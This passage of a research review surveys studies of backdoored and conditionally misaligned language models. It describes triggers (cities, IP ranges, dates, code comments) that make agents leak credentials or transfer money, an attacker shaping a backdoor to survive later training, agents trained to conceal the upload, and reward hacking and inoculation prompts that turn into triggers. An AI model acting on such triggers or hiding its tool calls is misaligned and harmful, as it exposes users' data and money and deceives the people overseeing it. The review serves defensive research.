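The researchers also considered a defender who has discovered one of the attacker's triggers, perhaps after an incident. That defender can skip the defensive backdoor and unlearn the known one directly. The question is then whether the attacker's other backdoors disappear with it:

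| Backdoors in the model | Models | Other backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Three | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| Four | 3 | 30 of 36 |
| Total | 9 | 52 of 60 (87%) |

Here "removed" means that the attack success rate fell below 5%. About one in eight of the other backdoors remained, so an operator who finds and unlearns one trigger should not assume that the model is clean.

Most of the backdoors that survived did so when the known backdoor was the one triggered by an IP address. In one case, after the IP backdoor was unlearned, another that transferred money whenever the user wrote in French still worked every time. Unlearning a city, language or register trigger nearly always removed the rest. The study doesn't explain the difference. The model may detect an address range by its digits, using features it doesn't need for the other triggers, so training on those features leaves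 the other backdoors intact. The IP trigger was also harder to plant with low-rank adaptation, which fits this guess but doesn't confirm it.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

A backdoored model has to at least detect the trigger and then carry out the payload, and an attack success rate measures only the combined result. Huang and colleagues could measure detection separately because their agents output a fixed phrase whenever they detected a trigger. They counted how often the phrase appeared, whether or not the payload followed, and called this the recognition rate.

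In three models that had learned to announce the defensive trigger and decline its payload, the recognition rate stayed at 100% while the attack success rate fell to zero. This shows that recognizing a trigger and acting on it can be separated, but not that they separate on their own, because the training examples taught exactly this behavior. The rerouted backdoors are better evidence that they can separate on their own, because those models kept announcing the original trigger while ignoring its payload without being trained to do so.

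The researchers then used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that the activations at each layer make more likely, to examine a model whose backdoor transferred money when the user's IP address was in the chosen range. Before the defence, words related to the trigger dominated the later layers. After it, the agent behaved normally even with the trigger present, but some of those words still ranked in the layers' top ten. The researchers take this as a sign that traces of awareness of the original trigger remain.

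The evidence is thin because it comes from one backdoor and one position in the text. The same words were also prominent in the poisoned model when the address was harmless, right up to the final layer. Their presence after the defence may therefore show only that the model has retained vocabulary from its poisoned training, not that it still detects the trigger.

If these agents still recognize the trigger, further training might reconnect it to a harmful action, much as the payload returned in the pirate experiments. No comparable test exists for them.

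The announcements made the experiment possible but also less realistic. An operator who saw "Magic location detected!" in an agent's logs would know that something was wrong, so a real attacker would leave the phrase out. The defence might work differently on a silent backdoor, because new training would have no shared phrase to overwrite. All the experiments used a single model and a single test suite, and the researchers describe their findings about what predicts whether a backdoor survives as tendencies rather than laws.

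### Ordinary training and reinforcement learning

Most developers who adapt an open model have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor. They fine-tune the model on their own tasks and may then use reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor survives this training in agents that fix software bugs. The trigger was a code comment that appeared in either the task description or a tool's output. Because the trigger was in code rather than the system prompt, an attacker could place it in a public repository and wait for an agent to read the file. The payload was a command that uploaded a file of passwords and keys.

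The researchers planted the backdoor in three open coding models from the Qwen family. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of agents solving similar problems and applied reinforcement learning with a reward for fixing bugs. They measured the attack success rate on 100 prompts at each stage:

| Model | After planting | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
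| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the effect, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. None of the models produced the payload on the 100 prompts without the trigger. By Huang and colleagues' definitions, all three backdoors would count as having partially survived.

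In a second test, the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work. The 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% before reinforcement learning to 12% after it, but the test used only 100 prompts, so chance could explain the increase. The other two models showed no change. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether such increases are repeatable and what might cause them. They also cite an earlier study of agents, *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning improved performance on ordinary tasks but left attack success essentially unchanged.

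As in the *Sleeper Agents* safety training, the developer did not put the trigger in the training tasks, so the reward did not train the models to drop the payload. For agents, carrying out the payload may reduce the reward only slightly even when the trigger does appear. A reward for fixing bugs doesn't penalise an agent for leaking a password file as long as it still fixes the bug, and the agents in the city experiments went back to the user's task after carrying out the payload. Reinforcement learning on task success might therefore leave such a backdoor in place even if some training prompts named the trigger city. This is an inference from how the rewards work, and none of these studies tests it on a system-prompt trigger.

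The survival rates in the table vary with the training setup. With an earlier split of the data, in which the stages shared some material, 40% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded after fine-tuning and 44% after reinforcement learning. More training on the same clean records lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. Training on records that the model had never seen then reduced it to 2%. This suggests that a developer should use fresh data and not simply train for longer, but the two runs differed in other ways. The fresh records came from failed attempts at the tasks, and that run was also much longer than the one that continued with the old data.

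An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's usual training. Zhan and colleagues gave the poisoned models additional training before the developer received them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The success rate ended at 36% in the 30-billion-parameter model and 22% in the smallest. The developer's training therefore protects much less against an attacker who expects it.

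The backdoor made these agents much worse at fixing bugs, which might have revealed it. The 30-billion-parameter model fixed 101 of 300 test bugs before the backdoor was planted and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared it with the original model would have noticed the drop, although not every agent backdoor necessarily reduces performance this much.

### A date that activates a silent tool call

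Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, used the date in the system prompt as the trigger. Their agent, which ran on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, executed only the command the user's request needed when the date was between 2015 and 2025, but also executed one that uploaded the user's stored credentials when the date was in 2026. Across 21 settings for the randomness of the model's output, the attack success rate averaged 99.6% and the false trigger rate averaged 0.7%.

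Here the attacker used reinforcement learning to shape the backdoor before release, whereas in the coding study an unsuspecting developer applied it afterwards. The high success rate shows that the attack worked on the released model, but the researchers didn't test whether it would still work after a later owner trained the model further.

The four researchers originally thought that reinforcement learning was important for teaching the agent to hide what it did. Six months later, they revised this view in *SilentCall*. The paper repeats the experiment with more test data and with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and it reports that supervised fine-tuning alone was enough. At the least random setting, none of the poisoned models mentioned the upload in their replies. When shown the same tool call and its result, the original model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The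 poisoned agents had learned to leave out the upload because the replies in their training examples never mentioned it.

The follow-up also found that fine-tuning, rather than the backdoor, caused a drop in score that the researchers had proposed as a possible sign of tampering. In the first study, the poisoned model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. For *SilentCall*, the researchers also trained a model on only the clean half of the data. In the 8-billion-parameter version, its score was within 0.3 points of the poisoned model's.

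A date trigger can activate the payload for every user at once, but testers can check years far more easily than cities. The experiments compared 2026 only with earlier years, so they don't show whether the payload would stop in 2027.

A tester may also be able to find the payload without the trigger. At a high temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, the poisoned agents made the harmful call in 2% to 4% of tests with an earlier date. The model trained only on clean data never did so in 12,000 attempts. The first study found false triggers mostly at low temperatures instead, but its peak of 2.2% was probably just two replies, since its other percentages fit a test set of about 89 conversations. The later figures come from 1,000 prompts, each repeated ten times. However, a real tester, unlike the researchers, would not know exactly which command to look for.

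An operator can also check each tool call before it runs. The monitor in *SilentCall* uses a small classifier to flag suspicious calls and a larger model to judge whether the user's request justifies them. It caught every harmful call and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the harmful calls carried the same payload, so this result doesn't show how well the monitor would handle others, such as a bank transfer that looks like one the user might have requested.

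## System prompts that become triggers by accident

Attackers or researchers chose most of the triggers described so far, but a model can also learn a trigger that nobody chose. This can happen when a developer's training data includes some bad examples and the model links bad behaviour with the setting in which they appeared, such as a coding template, a classroom exercise or a system prompt that the developer added as a precaution.

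The behaviour in these cases is usually emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in answers that had nothing to do with code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, and the rate rose to 65% when the questions resembled a coding task.

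Dubiński and colleagues tested three measures that developers use to lower the first of those rates: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three worked on the standard questions, but the models often still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data, which the researchers call conditional misalignment. Their usual test collects 100 answers to each of eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o judges the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or consist mainly of code, so insecure code alone doesn't count.

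### Diluting bad data with good

In one experiment, the good and bad training examples differed only in subject. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish had a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the same questions mentioned fish or the sea. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one planning a seafood dinner party. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers were less confined to these subjects, and it gave them to several standard questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

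This data has the same structure as data used to plant a backdoor. The safe recipes correspond to the secure code that Hubinger's model was trained to write when the prompt gave the year as 2023.

In a second experiment, the good examples had little in common with the bad ones. The researchers mixed the insecure code with everyday requests that GPT-4.1 had answered helpfully. They then asked the eight questions both with no system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. An operator might well write such a prompt if another program has to read the model's output.

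| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved under the coding prompt, though at a lower average rate than those in the table. The average rate rose with the share of insecure code, but cutting the share from 90% to 20% barely lowered it for GPT-4o. On some questions, the rate was highest at an intermediate share, so removing some of the bad data could make those answers worse. The researchers trained extra models to check that this pattern wasn't noise.

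The exact prompt didn't matter much. A template for a web application also set off the behaviour, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer did so to a lesser degree. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When its bad examples were poor security advice instead of code, a request to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to set off the behaviour.

### Fine-tuning on good data afterwards

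A developer who discovers the problem late may try to correct it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless replies. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions without the coding system prompt. With it, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. That is roughly 10 answers out of 2,400 across three models, so the later training had removed most of the triggered behaviour too. The effect also persisted in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different source of good data.

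Ordinary tests did not detect what remained. The retrained GPT-4o scored about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, whereas models trained only on insecure code had scored much worse.

Researchers at Anthropic found a much larger remainder in a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues described it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly, and had become broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then gave them safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests but persisted on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions as well as answering questions. On some of these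 tests, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. (This is a share of the original effect, not of all replies.)

Here the trigger is a kind of work rather than a phrase. A system prompt that gives the model tools and a job would presumably help set up that kind of work. The cause resembles the one in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, since safety training corrects behaviour most reliably on the kinds of prompt it includes.

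### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but not the replies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that prompt, but still often used capitals.

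The likely reason is that the prompt makes the unwanted habit more probable before training. Let p be the probability the model gives to the next token of the training reply. The loss for that token is −log p, and training pushes up the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. To use invented numbers, if p for a Spanish word is 0.01 without the prompt and 0.90 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so there is much less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

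Tan and colleagues used the same method against emergent misalignment. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Broad misalignment fell sharply in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and wrote insecure code even without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described general malice rather than flawed code.

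Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on small open models in a separate paper published the same month, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They mostly put the instruction in the user's message, because in early trials this harmed the models' abilities less than a system prompt did. The method reduced four unwanted behaviours: writing code that passes only the visible tests, judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambience, agreeing with wrong answers in mathematics, and writing toxic replies. Although every training example in the coding experiment was a cheat, two of the four inoculation prompts produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

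Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording could make a prompt much less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often fail to produce it, possibly because the original model refuses. Its researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt and chose the one that produced the most misalignment, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

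#### Inoculating against a planted backdoor

Tan and colleagues also tested the method against a deliberate attack. They built a dataset of 6,000 insecure coding examples with a trigger string in the user's message and 6,000 secure ones without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data made the model broadly misaligned when the string was present. They then added to every example the same system prompt, which described an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. This made the trigger largely ineffective under neutral system prompts.

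The defender didn't have to know the trigger or which examples the attacker poisoned. But prompts that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well, so the defender does have to guess what kind of backdoor to describe. Tan and colleagues didn't test triggers such as a stated year or a user's city, which aren't unusual tokens.

### Why the inoculation prompt can become a trigger

Inoculation weakens the training pressure towards the bad behaviour but does not remove it. Because the inoculation prompt is present whenever that pressure acts, the model can learn to misbehave when it sees the prompt and not otherwise. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that this accounts for some of the method's apparent success.

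This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant prompts should then work equally well. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a prompt that was similar to a successful one but left out the bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues also got much worse results from unrelated instructions. Still, the two effects may be hard to separate in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which a small Llama model was trained on risky financial advice. The prompts that best prevented misalignment after training were also the strongest triggers for it when he used them again.

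More worryingly, prompts other than the one used in training can also be triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with Tan's "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested them under different system prompts. The models gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and especially often under a prompt that encouraged them to offend people who are politically correct. The rate of misaligned answers varied by prompt and reached 31%. Neither prompt had this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

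A trigger can even mean the opposite of the training prompt. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could set off misalignment in their inoculated models trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar in models trained on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes, data that Betley's earlier paper had reported caused no broad misalignment. When Dubiński's team presented each question as material for a class, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, even with a statement in the prompt that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

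These results suggest that a model may respond more to the form or subject of a prompt than to its meaning. For example, a sentence about writing secure code can share nearly all its words with one about writing insecure code. A developer who adds an instruction to the system prompt to prevent a behaviour could therefore trigger it.

### The Hitler persona with and without inoculation

An earlier section described models trained on 90 facts from Hitler's biography, with a formatting instruction in the user's question as the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used the same data for a test with a known persona. They retrained GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" on every example, which gives the model an innocent explanation for the strange answers. They then asked the model its name, with the formatting instruction included, and counted replies that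 contained "Hitler".

| System prompt in the test | Models trained without inoculation | Models trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

With no system prompt, inoculation worked well in nine of the ten models. The researchers excluded the tenth from later tests because it had failed to suppress the persona. A developer might miss such a failure, since it appears only when a question includes the formatting instruction.

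The second row is the clearest evidence that inoculation created a new trigger. The prompt stopped the ordinary models from giving Hitler's name but made the inoculated ones give it almost every time. The third row is weaker evidence, because the request to be funny also raised the rate in models without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in the inoculated models at substantial rates, despite meaning the opposite of the original prompt. So did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

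Most of the inoculated models call themselves Hitler only when the question includes the formatting instruction and the system prompt is also suitable. The developer has accidentally split the trigger between the user and the operator, a split that is deliberate in the Composite Backdoor Attack. This makes the persona harder to find than it was before inoculation.

The effect on misaligned answers was smaller. Without a system prompt, inoculation reduced their rate from 11% to 6% on the eight standard questions. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was 13%, only slightly above the original 11%.

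A different inoculation prompt gave a much narrower trigger. It told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The full prompt produced Hitler's name 90% of the time, and some close paraphrases also produced it at high rates. None of the models gave the name without a system prompt, or when just "well-known" or "20th-century" was removed from the prompt. With only two inoculation prompts to compare, it isn't clear what makes one trigger broad and another narrow.

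### Training on the model's own replies

In the experiments above, the models learned off-policy, meaning from replies they hadn't written. In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, a model learns from replies it generated itself. An inoculation prompt might become a weaker trigger in on-policy training. If the prompt was already enough to make the model produce the bad reply, training on that reply should change the model little.

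Dubiński and colleagues tested this with false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. They also tested insecure code and bad security advice, where an educational request in the user's message served as the inoculation prompt. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated the inoculation prompt or resembled the educational request.

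| Model and training data | Another model's replies | Its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy training removed the effect in two cases, weakened it in others and made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B's results on trivia. In the trivia test, it stopped GPT-4.1 from misbehaving under similar or opposite prompts, but the exact inoculation prompt remained a trigger. Another experiment grouped training replies by their probability under the model being trained. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most probable replies to 8.7% with the second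 least probable group. Without inoculation, misalignment under the same prompt was higher in every group, at 17.9% to 24.9%, so inoculation reduced misalignment overall even when its own trigger was present.

Including written reasoning in the training replies may also help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, the rate was 6.3% in models trained on the same replies with the reasoning removed, so most of the improvement had another cause. Reply length may be the reason, since the replies that produced the 18.4% rate had at most eight words and the later ones had at least 20. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, which still had a rate of 17.0%.

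### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid's team used inoculation in reinforcement learning, with models that reasoned before answering. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude. The tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when the prompt is present. When MacDiarmid's team instead rewrote the prompts of existing examples and fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, particularly on agentic tasks, which is consistent with the off-policy results above.

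Zhao and colleagues got much less from inoculation when they tried it on Qwen3-4B with the flawed coding grader described earlier. Their inoculation prompt explained the loophole and told the model to exploit it. They then tested the trained models under four other conditions:

| System prompt in the test | Reward hacking after ordinary training | Reward hacking after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% |
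| None | 41.8% | 23.3% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% |
| Told not to cheat | 53.6% | 39.1% |

The inoculated models also solved fewer problems, with accuracy of 38% to 40%, compared with 43% to 45% after ordinary training. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points. Only the drop with no system prompt was larger than the usual spread, and only slightly.

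The three prompts with the highest cheating rates all asked for code in a set format, as the inoculation prompt had. This fits the idea that prompts resembling the training prompt bring back the behaviour. But cheating was also lowest without a system prompt after ordinary training, so the effect of the format may have nothing to do with inoculation.

MacDiarmid's team measured the broad misalignment that follows from reward hacking, while Zhao's measured the hacking itself, so their results don't directly conflict. The models also differed greatly in size, and Zhao's team tried only one inoculation prompt. That prompt described the loophole, which may have helped the small model find it and collect the reward more often.

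### Accidental triggers and planted backdoors

By the measures used for planted backdoors, some of these accidental triggers are well hidden. For GPT-4.1 trained on 90% insecure code, the coding system prompt had the equivalent of a 43.3% attack success rate and a false trigger rate below 2.1%, a difference of at least 41 percentage points. The most specific of Zhao's four planted backdoors, the homunculus, had a narrowness of 39.3 points before the researchers added their penalty. In both cases the rule is in the model's weights, but the comparison of the figures is rough. Zhao's figure averages over several other system prompts, while the false trigger rate for GPT-4.1 comes only from tests with no system prompt. Including other coding prompts would have lowered the GPT-4.1 difference.

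An accidental trigger has no designer who knows what it is or waits to use it. It is also fuzzier than a planted one, which may depend on a single city or year. The fish-recipe models, for example, responded to boats, fishermen and the maritime industry. This makes both testers and ordinary users more likely to set off the trigger by chance. If a model was trained on bad code, this may happen in any product that helps people program.

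Unlike most victims of an attack, the developer also has access to the data that caused the problem. A developer that knows some coding examples were bad can repeat its safety tests in coding templates, and one that knows training used a particular inoculation prompt can repeat them with rewordings of that prompt, including versions with the opposite meaning. This is harder when the bad examples went unnoticed. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that even a much broader set of tests would reliably catch unknown triggers. They suggest also using tools such as SURF, which Murray and colleagues built to find unintended behaviours that arise from how developers combine training data from sources with different formats and styles.
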